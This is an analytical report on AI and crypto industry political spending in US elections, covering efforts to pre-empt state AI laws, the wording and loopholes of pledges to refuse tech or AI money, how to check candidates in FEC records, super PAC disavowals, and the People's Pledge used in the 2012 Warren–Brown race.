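Brown might well have lost without Fairshake's spending, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven. His seat also made little difference to the law. Republicans would have won the Senate, and with it control of the Banking Committee, even if Brown had kept his seat. The Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 30, so one vote would not have changed the outcome.

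There are other explanations for the law. Trump had promised during his campaign to help the industry, and his family had a stake in a company that issued its own stablecoin. A House committee had already approved a stablecoin bill in July 2023. In May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader cryptocurrency bill. Companies were also already selling stablecoins to the public, and supporters of the law argued that federal rules would make the coins safer.

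The money is more likely to have mattered among Democrats. Eighteen Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, and the bill needed some of them to reach the 60 votes that end debate. They had just seen what happened to Brown, and Fairshake had announced that it already had more than $100 million for 2026. Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whom Fairshake had helped with about $10 million in 2024, voted for the bill. But he had been friendly to the industry before it helped him, and in May 2025 he joined other Democrats in blocking the bill until Republicans agreed to changes, which suggests that the donor had not simply bought his vote. The record is consistent with fear, gratitude or honest agreement, and probably with some of each.

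Stablecoin policy, like sugar policy, was a technical subject that the industry cared about intensely and few voters followed, and there was little organized money on the other side. AI donors face a harder task because a well-funded rival network opposes them, voters have opinions about AI, and state officials of both parties want to keep their powers.

### What AI donors have obtained

Leading the Future's donors most wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. The largest attempt to do so was a budget bill the House passed in May 2025, which would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The network launched the next month, in response to that defeat.

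By November 2025 Republicans were circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress did not adopt that either. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 setting up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the same article reports, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

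These moves gave the industry some of what it wanted, but they are weaker than a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. It is also hard to credit the super PACs with the executive order, because Trump signed it before the 2026 primaries began, and advisers such as David Sacks, a technology investor, already favored light regulation.

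Colorado shows how the industry can gain without Congress. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits are a more obvious explanation for that retreat than campaign money.

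Proposals in Congress were getting narrower. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced AI (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

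The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors or laws that apply to everyone. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Trahan's proposal is closer to what Public First Action wants, but it would defeat much of the purpose of pre-emption for a company that wants one set of rules nationwide.

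None of these bills had become law by the end of November, and neither AI network had the federal law it was asking for. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

Congress's failure to pre-empt state AI laws is stronger evidence against Ocasio-Cortez's claim than the lack of federal regulation is for it. Congress has imposed no general safety rules on AI companies, and she could answer that this is what the industry paid for. But Congress often fails to pass laws on subjects where no lobby is spending heavily, and its inaction left in force the state laws that Leading the Future's donors most wanted to replace.

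It is too early to treat that failure as final, though. The politicians AI money helped elect in 2026 don't take office until January 2027, and the stablecoin law came eight months after the election that Fairshake tried to influence. The new House will have a Democratic majority, and many of its members want stricter rules. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Opponents of strict rules therefore need only enough votes in one chamber to sustain a veto, and a super PAC can secure those much more easily than a majority for pre-emption.

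## Deciding which money to refuse, and checking that it was refused

A politician who agrees with Ocasio-Cortez still has to turn her appeal into a promise specific enough that a violation would be clear. For direct donations, the promise has to specify which companies it covers, which people at those companies, and what amount is too small to matter. It also needs a start date and a rule for handling forbidden donations that arrive anyway.

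Two groups had already written pledges that a candidate could use. End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics and supports Democrats, has asked candidates since 2018 to refuse money from corporate PACs. Its current program also asks them to support a ban on stock trading by members of Congress and to promise to work against dark money. By 4 May 2026, 204 candidates had joined, according to End Citizens United's *Memo* (2026). The No Big Tech Money pledge is more detailed, so it is the better one to examine.

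### The No Big Tech Money pledge, clause by clause

Emily Southard, the project's executive director, told the advocacy group Accountable Tech that she had earlier worked on a similar pledge against fossil fuel money. Candidates who sign the technology version promise to refuse contributions over $200 from the corporate PACs, named executives or lobbyists of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

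The organizers took their list from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that Congress never passed. Under the bill's criteria, according to No Big Tech Money's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must run an online service with at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users, and have a market value or U.S. sales above $550 billion. It must also be a "critical trading partner", which roughly means that other businesses depend on it to reach their customers.

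OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list, so a signer could accept the full $7,000 from Greg Brockman without breaking the pledge. The organizers could add an AI developer that later met the criteria, but a venture capital firm would stay off the list however much it spent on elections, because it runs no platform. The pledge still covers some important AI money. All five listed companies develop AI, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic.

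"Named executives" is a term from securities law. It usually means a company's chief executive, its chief financial officer and the next three highest-paid executives, so this clause covers about 25 people across the five companies at any time. It doesn't cover a founder who has left management but still owns billions of dollars in shares. The lobbyist clause covers many more people, because it includes lobbyists at outside firms who represent one of the five companies along with other clients.

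Donations from ordinary employees are exempt because, the organizers reason, they do not send "the same political signal" as gifts from executives and lobbyists. But employees supply a lot of the direct money from AI developers. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns by the end of March, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. The Anthropic donors gave an average of more than $12,500 each, so there were only about 70. Alex Bores received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, over eighteen times what a corporate PAC could have given him across a primary and a general election.

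OpenAI had no corporate PAC. Anthropic announced one in April, and by late May it had raised $119,019 from staff but had not yet chosen any candidates. At that point, a candidate who refused only corporate PAC money would not have turned down any money from either company.

Still, there is a good argument for the exemption, because employees often disagree with their employers about politics. Mission Local (2026) found that staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI had given hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress, although OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed his AI safety bill. It would be inaccurate for a pledge to treat the OpenAI employees' gifts as the company's money. But AI employees can also own very valuable shares, and when dozens of colleagues each give the same candidate the legal maximum, the candidate has reason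 to notice where they work. A campaign could address this by capping the total it accepts from the staff of any one AI company, which would still let an individual engineer give.

The $200 threshold is sensible because it roughly matches the disclosure rules. A campaign must name a donor in its FEC reports only once that person's gifts total more than $200, so outsiders could not check a stricter promise. But the pledge refers to contributions over $200, not to totals, so two $150 gifts from a Google lobbyist would appear in the FEC's records without clearly breaking the promise. The pledge would be better if it used the donor's total. Small gifts may also worry voters less. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat from California, has been steering modest sums from technology donors to his colleagues on that theory, according to The Information.

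Signers promise to refuse money from the day they sign, and the organizers consider the promise lifelong. Signers may keep what they have already received, so a candidate could deposit an executive's $3,500 check on Monday and sign on Tuesday. This makes signing easier, but critics may not accept the distinction between past and future money. ABC 17 News reports that several Democrats came under pressure to return contributions linked to Palantir. A stricter pledge would require candidates to return any such money received since the start of the election cycle.

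Under the last clause, if somebody reports a forbidden gift, the organizers investigate and give the candidate one week to return it. The candidate may instead give the same amount to an organization that opposes the big technology companies' monopolies and isn't part of the coalition behind the pledge. The organizers remove candidates who do neither from their public list of signers.

That week starts when the organizers notify the campaign, not when the money arrives. They admit they cannot actively monitor contributions, so if nobody outside the campaign notices a gift, the campaign can spend it before election day, return an equal sum months later, and stay on the list.

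### Testing three definitions on five cases

A campaign that found both existing pledges too narrow could write a broader one. For example, it could refuse money from the PAC of any company that develops AI, and from any person with more than $1 million invested in AI companies. The table applies this definition and the two existing ones to five kinds of support a Democrat might receive.

| Support | No Big Tech Money | Corporate PACs only | Anyone with a large AI stake |
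|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 check from Google's PAC | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $3,500 from investor Ron Conway | Accept | Accept | Refuse if his AI holdings exceed $1 million |
| $500 from an OpenAI engineer | Accept | Accept | Depends on the value of the engineer's shares |
| Think Big advertisement | Nothing to refuse | Nothing to refuse | Nothing to refuse |
| Public First advertisement | Nothing to refuse | Nothing to refuse | Nothing to refuse |

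The two existing pledges lead to the same result in every case considered here. They would differ on a personal check from Microsoft's chief executive, which only No Big Tech Money forbids, and on a donation from a bank's PAC, which only the corporate PAC pledge forbids.

Conway is a difficult case because he is both a backer of Leading the Future and an established Democratic donor. Follow the Crypto's *Ron Conway*, a record drawn from FEC data, shows that in 2025 he gave more than $2 million to HMP, a super PAC that supports House Democrats, and another $578,200 to the party's House campaign committee. No candidate's personal pledge would affect either sum. His direct gifts are much smaller, and some candidates may not have asked for them. On 30 September 2025, sixteen House Democrats each received $3,230.77 from him, to within a cent. The same day he gave $91,000 to the Jeffries Battleground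 Protection Fund, a joint fundraising committee, which collects large checks and divides them among its members. The matching sums suggest that most or all of the sixteen received shares of one large check. A candidate with a broad pledge would have to watch for such money and return it.

The broad definition also requires information that campaigns don't have, because donors state their employer and occupation but not their investments. An engineer at OpenAI may own shares worth several million dollars or may have started last month. The campaign would have to ask donors what they own or refuse everybody who works at an AI company, which would make the pledge a ban on donations from employees.

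Neither advertisement gives the candidate any money, so a promise about gifts doesn't cover them. The People's Pledge, in which rival candidates agree on a penalty for outside advertising, was meant to address that problem.

### Whether money for AI safeguards counts

Even if candidates could refuse advertisements, they would have to decide whether to object to those from Public First's network, whose donors want stricter rules than Leading the Future does. Democrats argued about this in three primaries, starting with Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina.

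Foushee, a sitting member of the House, faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner who supported a moratorium on data centers. Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, spent about $1.6 million supporting Foushee. That was nearly three times the $550,000 her campaign had reported raising by 11 February, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Foushee won by about 1,200 votes. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam wrote in her concession.

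The objection to Foushee was stronger than it would have been for most candidates because she was one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI. Dayen (2026) pointed out that the network was also paying for $300,000 in advertisements for a second co-chair, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, and saw "at least the suggestion of a conflict of interest." Hundreds of residents who opposed a planned data center near the town of Apex had signed an open letter asking the candidates to reject the industry's super PAC money. When a high school student asked Foushee whether she would accept the money, she did not respond.

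Foushee said that contributions did not influence her work. Five days before the primary, while the advertisements were running, she called reports that Anthropic was retreating from its safety commitments "deeply troubling". But her office's statement, *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), also sided with Anthropic against the Defense Department, which was pressing the company over the use of its AI for surveillance and weapons. The statement is therefore weak evidence either way about whether contributions influenced her.

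Foushee's actions that summer are better evidence. With Greg Casar of Texas and Sara Jacobs of California, she introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax large AI companies and use the money to create jobs for people who lose theirs to AI (Common Dreams (2026)). It is hard to see why a legislator working for AI companies would propose a tax on them. Still, sponsoring a bill with little chance of passing does little to alienate donors, and she had good reason after the primary to show her independence.

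It is also not entirely clear whose money helped her. Allam and many reporters called Jobs and Democracy Anthropic's super PAC, although Anthropic had barred its gift from being spent on elections. The company disclosed that restriction only in April, when asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. By then the primary was over, and FEC records still did not show who had funded Jobs and Democracy.

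The restriction only partly separates Anthropic from the network's politics. Public First Action ran an advertisement telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging them to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may legally count as public education, which Anthropic's gift can fund. Anthropic's executives and employees also gave directly to Public First PAC, which passed $3.3 million on to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First's advertisements count as AI money in the sense used here because people at an AI company helped pay for them.

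Saikat Chakrabarti, Wiener's rival in the San Francisco primary and Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, accused him of helping the AI lobby weaken the state's rules. "As his reward, he gets a huge super PAC," Chakrabarti wrote on X, as quoted by New India Abroad.

Wiener's two AI bills show what Chakrabarti had in mind. SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to adopt a plan to keep it from causing serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risks. Chakrabarti is right that Wiener's second bill was weaker, but the veto is enough to explain the change without assuming that anyone promised Wiener a reward.

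Many of Wiener's donors seem to have chosen him because of the stricter bill. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites his work on SB 1047 as a main reason to support him. Unlike Foushee, whose dispute was about advertising, Wiener also had direct gifts he could have returned. His campaign had received more than $110,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March.

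In Manhattan, Bores's opponents attacked him over the advertisements and the donors behind them. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, said the most important question was whether regulators "are in the pocket of the AI industry", according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). He told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", Fortune (2026) reports. Micah Lasher called himself the only candidate on the stage without a big AI company's backing. Bores answered that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. His reply was fair, because a candidate who refuses every AI donation can still benefit when an AI super PAC attacks a rival.

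A promise to take no AI PAC money would not have distinguished these three candidates, whose dispute was about employees' gifts and outside spending. In 2025, Schlossberg's campaign received $8,500 from all PACs and other committees, Lasher's $3,000 and Bores's $750, according to the FEC (2026). By that measure, Bores was the most independent of the three, though he was the one the other two accused. Schlossberg could truthfully have said that he took no AI PAC money, and Bores very probably could have said the same.

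People who would refuse money from both sides argue that any AI company has a stake in how Congress regulates it. Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". A company may sincerely want safety rules and also prefer rules that suit it better than its competitors. The Nation (2026) complained that each company "tries to convince us they are the good ones" while they all oppose candidates who would take on the AI lobby.

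Others would refuse only money meant to prevent regulation. Casar's appeal to Democrats targeted Leading the Future and "AI billionaires that are lobbying for no regulation", which does not rule out money from Public First. Supporters of this narrower approach can point out that Anthropic has asked for rules that would bind Anthropic itself, including government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. They can also argue that if only the candidates who want safeguards refuse AI money, all of it will go to their opponents.

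The choice depends on the purpose of the pledge. If the aim is to pass stronger AI laws, refusing help from people who want those laws makes little sense. But Ocasio-Cortez's argument was about authority and trust. A legislator who owes her seat partly to Anthropic's executives will have trouble convincing the public that she can regulate Anthropic fairly, even if she does. That reasoning applies to both kinds of money, so a pledge based on her post should explicitly cover both.

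### Checking a candidate in the FEC's records

Anyone can check a candidate for Congress on the FEC's website, free of charge. A reasonable search goes as follows:

1. Find the candidate's main campaign committee and note its number, since many committees have similar names.
2. Compare what the committee received from individuals with what it received from PACs and other committees.
3. Search the individual gifts by employer, trying several spellings of each company's name. Then search for executives and investors by their own names.
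4. List the PACs and other committees that gave to the campaign, and look up who funds each of them.
5. Look up independent spending for and against the candidate separately, because none of it passes through the campaign.

Employer searches miss some donors and include others by mistake. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from a person who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Some investors give the name of a family office as their employer or describe themselves as retired.

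The records also arrive late. Campaigns report quarterly for most of an election year, and their reports for January to March 2026 were due on 15 April (The Downballot, 2026). A reader who looked up a candidate on 26 March, the day of Ocasio-Cortez's post, would usually have found no money received after December, unless the candidate had an early primary.

The delay matters most just before an election. Ocasio-Cortez's last full report before the vote on 5 November 2024 covered gifts received up to 16 October, according to ProPublica's *Alexandria Ocasio Cortez For Congress PRE-GENERAL Filings*. Her next report came on 5 December, according to ProPublica's *Alexandria Ocasio Cortez For Congress*. Between the two, a campaign must notify the FEC within 48 hours of receiving a gift of $1,000 or more. A $500 check from an OpenAI engineer on 20 October would therefore have become public a month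 after the election.

Campaigns can also correct their reports long afterwards. Ocasio-Cortez's campaign amended its October 2020 report in March 2022. The latest version is therefore the one to use when checking an old race, and a difference between versions is not enough to show that a candidate concealed something.

### Ocasio-Cortez's own receipts

The same search works on the politician who called for the pledge. Her committee is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for Congress, number C00639591. The FEC's summary for 2025, which it produced nine days before her post, shows these figures:

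| Source | Amount | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | $23,345,864 | 98.7% |
| PACs and other committees | $12,050 | 0.05% |
| Everything else | $300,131 | 1.3% |
| Total | $23,658,045 | 100% |

PACs and other committees supplied about one dollar in 2,000. Foushee's campaign got about half of its much smaller total, $183,250 of $361,920, from such committees.

Ocasio-Cortez's campaign manager said in April 2025 that she "doesn't take a dollar from lobbyists or corporate PACS", Common Dreams reported. The $12,050 is not evidence against that, because that line of the summary also covers money from labor unions, advocacy groups and other politicians' committees. Only the itemized list can show whether any of it came from a company's PAC.

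The money from individuals is harder to check. In the first half of 2025 she received 736,000 contributions averaging $20, according to Wright (2025). Her campaign's reports do not have to name people who give so little. A Google engineer who sent her $20 nine times would not appear in them, though $180 would give a legislator little reason to favor Google.

Larger gifts are better documented, but the records aren't always useful. On 9 June 2026, two weeks before New York's primary, Ocasio-Cortez's campaign filed the FEC's *48-Hour Notice of Contributions/Loans Received* (2026) for three gifts totalling $8,000. It lists all three donors as "not employed". There is no reason to suspect any of them, but a retired technology investor can use the same description as a retired teacher, and a search by employer will find neither.

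Researchers can use these records to test a promise about corporate PACs. With enough effort, they could also test the No Big Tech Money pledge, because the named executives and registered lobbyists it covers appear on public lists. But the records can't confirm that a candidate refused everyone with a large AI stake. Broader definitions leave the public more dependent on the candidate's word.

### Corporate money that arrives through leadership PACs

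The step people most often skip is looking up who funds the committees that gave to a campaign. Josh Riley, a Democratic congressman from New York, promises to take no corporate PAC money, but Kalra (2026), in *How corporate PAC money gets to Democrats who swore it off*, found that he had taken money from leadership PACs associated with two other House Democrats, Ted Lieu and Seth Moulton. Donors to those committees included Google, BlackRock and General Electric.

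Riley's own report names only the two committees. Google's money went into an account with everyone else's, so nobody can say that its particular dollars reached him. Riley's adviser told Kalra that Riley had "never accepted a dime of corporate PAC money", which is literally true. Riley was also one of the sixteen Democrats who received $3,230.77 from Conway, which his pledge allows.

Many candidates are in the same position. Cait Conley ran in a closely contested New York district, and nearly half of her contributions from federal PACs came from committees that had taken corporate PAC money. One of those committees was the leadership PAC of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.

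End Citizens United says these candidates are keeping their word. A spokesperson told Kalra that money from a leadership PAC does "not, in any way, equate to accepting corporate PAC money". Michael Beckel of Issue One, a nonprofit that studies money in politics, said the difference might matter because a company that gives directly to a candidate hopes for a relationship with that candidate, which it doesn't get by giving through somebody else's committee.

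The Political Integrity Project, which grades candidates on their anti-corruption commitments, disagrees. Its co-founder Daniel Lobo-Lewis said that the leadership PACs' pool of money "is definitely dirtied by the corporate money". He wants candidates to start by refusing direct corporate donations, and later refuse leadership PACs, joint fundraising committees and eventually super PACs. Both groups have a stake in the argument, since End Citizens United's pledge looks much less impressive if its signers receive corporate money by another route, and the Political Integrity Project promotes its own pledge.

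They disagree partly because End Citizens United worries about contact between a company and a legislator, while Lobo-Lewis worries about where the money comes from. Kalla and Broockman's experiment gives some support to the first view, since donors in it had a better chance of meeting a member of Congress or a top aide. A check from Lieu gives Riley no particular reason to meet Google's lobbyist.

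But the company still has contact with the politician who runs the leadership PAC, who is often more powerful than the candidates it supports. Jeffries has far more say than Conley over which AI bills Democrats support. Newcomers who depend on his help have a reason to follow him, so a company could gain from a friendly party leader even if it never spoke to them. The most important promise about AI money would therefore be for party leaders to keep AI companies' PAC money out of their leadership PACs. Other candidates could ask for this promise before accepting a leader's check, but that would be awkward because newcomers also rely on these gifts to build ties with future colleagues.

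### Trackers

Several groups have built websites so that readers don't have to search the FEC's records themselves. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched AI Money Watch in June 2026. At launch, it covered 21 races in which Leading the Future had spent money and 13 candidates the network had endorsed, according to Common Dreams (2026). It follows only that network, so a reader who looked up Foushee would not find the $1.6 million that Jobs and Democracy spent on her.

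Other sites have different gaps. The Tech Oversight Project gives totals for the groups but not for each candidate's donors. Guardrails Alliance traces money from Leading the Future's donors to the races where the network spent it, but it also raises money to oppose the network. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists employees' gifts, with a warning that the employer's name is sometimes wrong. A missing entry on any one of these sites is poor evidence that a candidate took no AI money.

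Molly White's Tech Influence Watch is the most useful source for judging a pledge because it separates direct contributions from super PAC spending, although it combines AI money with cryptocurrency money. White's *Election results* lists $326,784 in direct contributions to Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat whom Leading the Future endorsed, and $2,835,723 in super PAC support for him. Torres could have refused about a tenth of the total by returning the direct contributions.

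## Dealing with advertisements a candidate cannot refuse

Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, had the same problem as Torres. Shortly before her primary on 19 May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed them both, and its affiliate Think Big paid for advertisements praising Hoyle. Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* put the cost at $292,419. None of that money passed through her campaign, so she could not return it. She could only decide what to say about it, and her answer changed within days.

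Hoyle's first statement to Transformer sounded critical, saying AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people." Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, said she had neither sought the endorsement nor known of it in advance. Soon after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, her office sent a friendlier statement and then revised it several times. In the last version, Hoyle said the network had endorsed her because it was "working to build a broader coalition around AI regulation".

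Walrod also told Transformer, "There's no finances to necessarily reject here." He was right that the campaign had received no money, but he added that, to the office's knowledge, Leading the Future had not spent anything on Hoyle. Public filings already showed Think Big's advertisements by then. Transformer acknowledged that her staff may not have known the two groups were connected. One of the advertisements, which ArcaMax quotes, praised Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma" and "fighting for local jobs", and she went on to win the primary.

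According to Walrod, the endorsement of Hoyle came after she filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. She may not have asked for the support, but she could have declined to answer the questionnaire, as can any candidate who wants nothing from an AI network.

Her change of tone is weak evidence that her position on state AI laws has changed. In 2025 she called an attempt to pre-empt them "outrageous". In 2026 she asked for a "broad federal framework", which Leading the Future also wants, but she didn't say it should override state laws.

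Making Our Tomorrow, a super PAC funded by Meta, supported Paul Kendrick, a Democrat running for the Illinois House of Representatives, and three other Democrats before the state's primary on 17 March. Kendrick told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want its support, Transformer reports. The Chicagoland Journal reported that Adam Braun, another of the four, was already under attack from his opponent's campaign for support from "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

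Rallies' *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, an item on a news feed for investors, put the spending for Kendrick at roughly $142,000. He had no way to return any benefit he got from those advertisements. He advanced to the general election, according to Ballotpedia's *Paul Kendrick*.

### Silence and disavowal

Many candidates say nothing. Leading the Future endorsed Rob Menendez of New Jersey along with Hoyle and Torres. Menendez's office didn't respond to Transformer, and Torres's spokesman didn't answer its specific questions.

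A candidate can benefit from saying nothing about the advertisements. They keep running, the candidate doesn't offend a group that could support an opponent next time, and voters may never learn that AI investors paid for them. But if an opponent tells voters, the candidate has to explain both the money and why they didn't mention it.

A candidate can disavow an advertisement by saying publicly that they don't want the help, as Kendrick did and as a letter in April asked Democrats to do. This gives voters some information and may embarrass the group into stopping. But the group can keep running advertisements, and the candidate loses nothing if it does, so a candidate who hopes the advertisements continue can issue the same statement as one who wants them to stop.

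Candidates also find it harder to disavow spending by groups they agree with than by groups they oppose. Before New York's primary in June 2026, a super PAC called American Priorities promised $2 million to help three progressive candidates for Congress, including Claire Valdez. The Politics Brief, a New York newsletter, reported that two of her opponents accused her of breaking a pledge to denounce super PAC spending. Valdez said she had known nothing about the spending, but she partly defended it, saying that AI, cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups were spending millions and that some people were countering them "by also spending money".

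A promise to disavow would mean more if it specified in advance what the candidate would do. The candidate could promise that, within a day of the first public report, they would name the group and ask it to withdraw its advertisements, whichever side it was on. They could not claim ignorance for long, because a group that spends more than $10,000 on independent advertising must tell the FEC within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before an election, it must report sums above $1,000 within 24 hours.

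### What a candidate may say to a super PAC

A candidate may ask an outside group not to run advertisements, though candidates sometimes suggest that the law keeps them from talking about such groups at all. The coordination rules are meant to stop a campaign and a group from planning advertisements together. In August 2012, a bankers' super PAC was considering advertisements against Elizabeth Warren, then a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Massachusetts. *Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman 2014) recounts that her campaign wrote to the group asking it to stay out, and the group did.

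The FEC decides whether an advertisement is coordinated by looking at who paid for it, what it contains, and how the campaign and the group that paid for it dealt with each other. If a candidate privately asks a super PAC for an advertisement, or shares unpublished plans that shape one, its cost can count as an illegal contribution. But a request on a public website does not count as coordination, and a super PAC may base its advertisements on material the campaign has published.

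Campaigns use this exception for a practice called red-boxing. They post a message on their own website for friendly groups to find, often inside the red border that gives the practice its name. The message may list the points to make about each candidate and the voters who need to hear them, in phrases such as "older voters need to see". The American Prospect reports that candidates also often leave attacks on their opponents to super PACs so that they can claim to be running a positive campaign.

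A candidate could disavow AI super PACs in an interview while giving them instructions on a campaign website. A pledge about outside spending should rule out this practice, known as red-boxing. That promise would be unusually easy to check, because the instructions have to be public to be legal.

The rules are looser for issue advertisements, which may praise or criticize a candidate but don't ask for a vote. According to Sitaraman, under the 2013 rules groups could coordinate these advertisements with a congressional campaign until 90 days before the election. A pledge can forbid such coordination too.

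### How the People's Pledge works

Disavowal costs the candidate nothing, and the People's Pledge was designed to change that. It is an agreement between opponents that each will pay a penalty when an outside group helps them. Warren and Scott Brown, the Republican senator she was trying to unseat, signed the first one in January 2012. It was a page and a half long and worked like this:

1. An outside group airs a television, radio or online advertisement that supports one candidate or attacks the other.
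2. The campaigns find out who paid, how much it cost and how long it will run. Television stations keep public records of political advertising, and their sales staff will usually tell a campaign what others have bought.
3. Within three days, the campaign that benefits pays half the cost from its own funds.
4. The money goes to a charity that the opponent chooses.

The pledge covered individuals, companies, nonprofits, super PACs and the political parties. It left out mail, canvassing and telephone calls. The candidates also promised not to coordinate advertising with anyone and to work together to close any loopholes.

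Sitaraman, then Warren's policy director, explains that the drafters kept the pledge short so that journalists and voters could read it without a lawyer. As a result, one clause, read literally, makes the candidate under attack pay the penalty, though a parallel clause makes it clear that the other candidate should pay. The mistake did little harm because nobody expected a court to enforce the pledge. A lawsuit would take too long, and a candidate who refused to pay would face bad press before election day.

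A group that wants to help a candidate has reason not to advertise for her, because its advertisements take money out of her campaign account. A campaign usually prefers a dollar of its own to a dollar of outside advertising, because it decides what its own advertisements say and when they run.

In the 2026 version, as The American Prospect describes it, a candidate gives up 50% of the cost of advertising by a registered PAC and 75% of the cost of advertising by a dark-money super PAC. Hoyle had signed no such agreement. If she had, and if the whole sum counted as covered advertising, Think Big's help would have had these consequences:

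| Penalty rate | Hoyle's campaign pays | Advertising she gains beyond the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $146,210 | $146,210 |
| 75% | $219,314 | $73,105 |
| 100% | $292,419 | $0 |

It isn't obvious which of the two 2026 rates would have applied. Think Big is registered with the FEC and reports its donors, which suggests the 50% rate, but its network also includes a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors. A pledge with two rates has to define dark money so that candidates can tell which rate applies.

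The last column shows a weakness that Sitaraman points out. If the rate is below 100%, the candidate still gets advertising at a discount. A network with tens of millions of dollars might consider this worthwhile, leaving bad publicity as the only deterrent. At 100% the discount disappears, but a large advertising campaign could bankrupt the candidate it was meant to help.

AI spending is large enough to create a real danger that candidates will break the agreement rather than pay. At the 50% rate, Valerie Foushee would have owed about $800,000 for Jobs and Democracy's help, more than her campaign had reported raising as of three weeks before the primary. Her opponent, Nida Allam, received more than $1 million in help from American Priorities, according to The American Prospect, and would have owed about $500,000.

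Races with several candidates cause another problem, because an attack on one of them may help all the others. If the candidates in Manhattan had signed a pledge, somebody would have owed about $4 million for Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores. Sitaraman suggests charging each of the attacked candidate's opponents in proportion to the money in their accounts. Five Democrats who signed a pledge for a House primary in Massachusetts in 2013 agreed to a weaker rule, under which a candidate would pay if the attacking group had endorsed them. If the group had endorsed nobody, the candidates who benefited would only have to post a notice on their websites for 24 hours.

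### What happened in Massachusetts

Crossroads GPS, a conservative group, had spent $1.12 million attacking Warren by December 2011, and the League of Conservation Voters had bought advertisements against Brown. Each candidate could plausibly expect the other to receive more outside help, which Sitaraman thinks may explain why both signed.

Outside groups broke the terms twice, both times to help Brown. A small PAC ran online advertisements in early March 2012, and his campaign agreed to a penalty of $327. Later that month the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, ran advertisements supporting his position on oil taxes. Brown's campaign argued that the pledge did not cover issue advertisements, but agreed to pay almost $35,000 and to treat such advertisements as covered from then on. After that, outside groups stayed off the air until election day, when Warren won.

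Common Cause, a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics, compared the race with three other competitive Senate races that year. The group's *A Plea for A Pledge* summarizes the study, and Sitaraman gives each state's shares.

| Senate race, 2012 | Outside groups' share of all spending | Spending with undisclosed donors |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (pledge) | 9% | $3.3 million |
| Virginia | 62% | $19.8 million |
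| Ohio | 47% | $14.1 million |
| Wisconsin | 64% | $13.6 million |

The tone was different too. In Massachusetts 36% of television advertisements were negative, compared with an average of 84% in the other three states.

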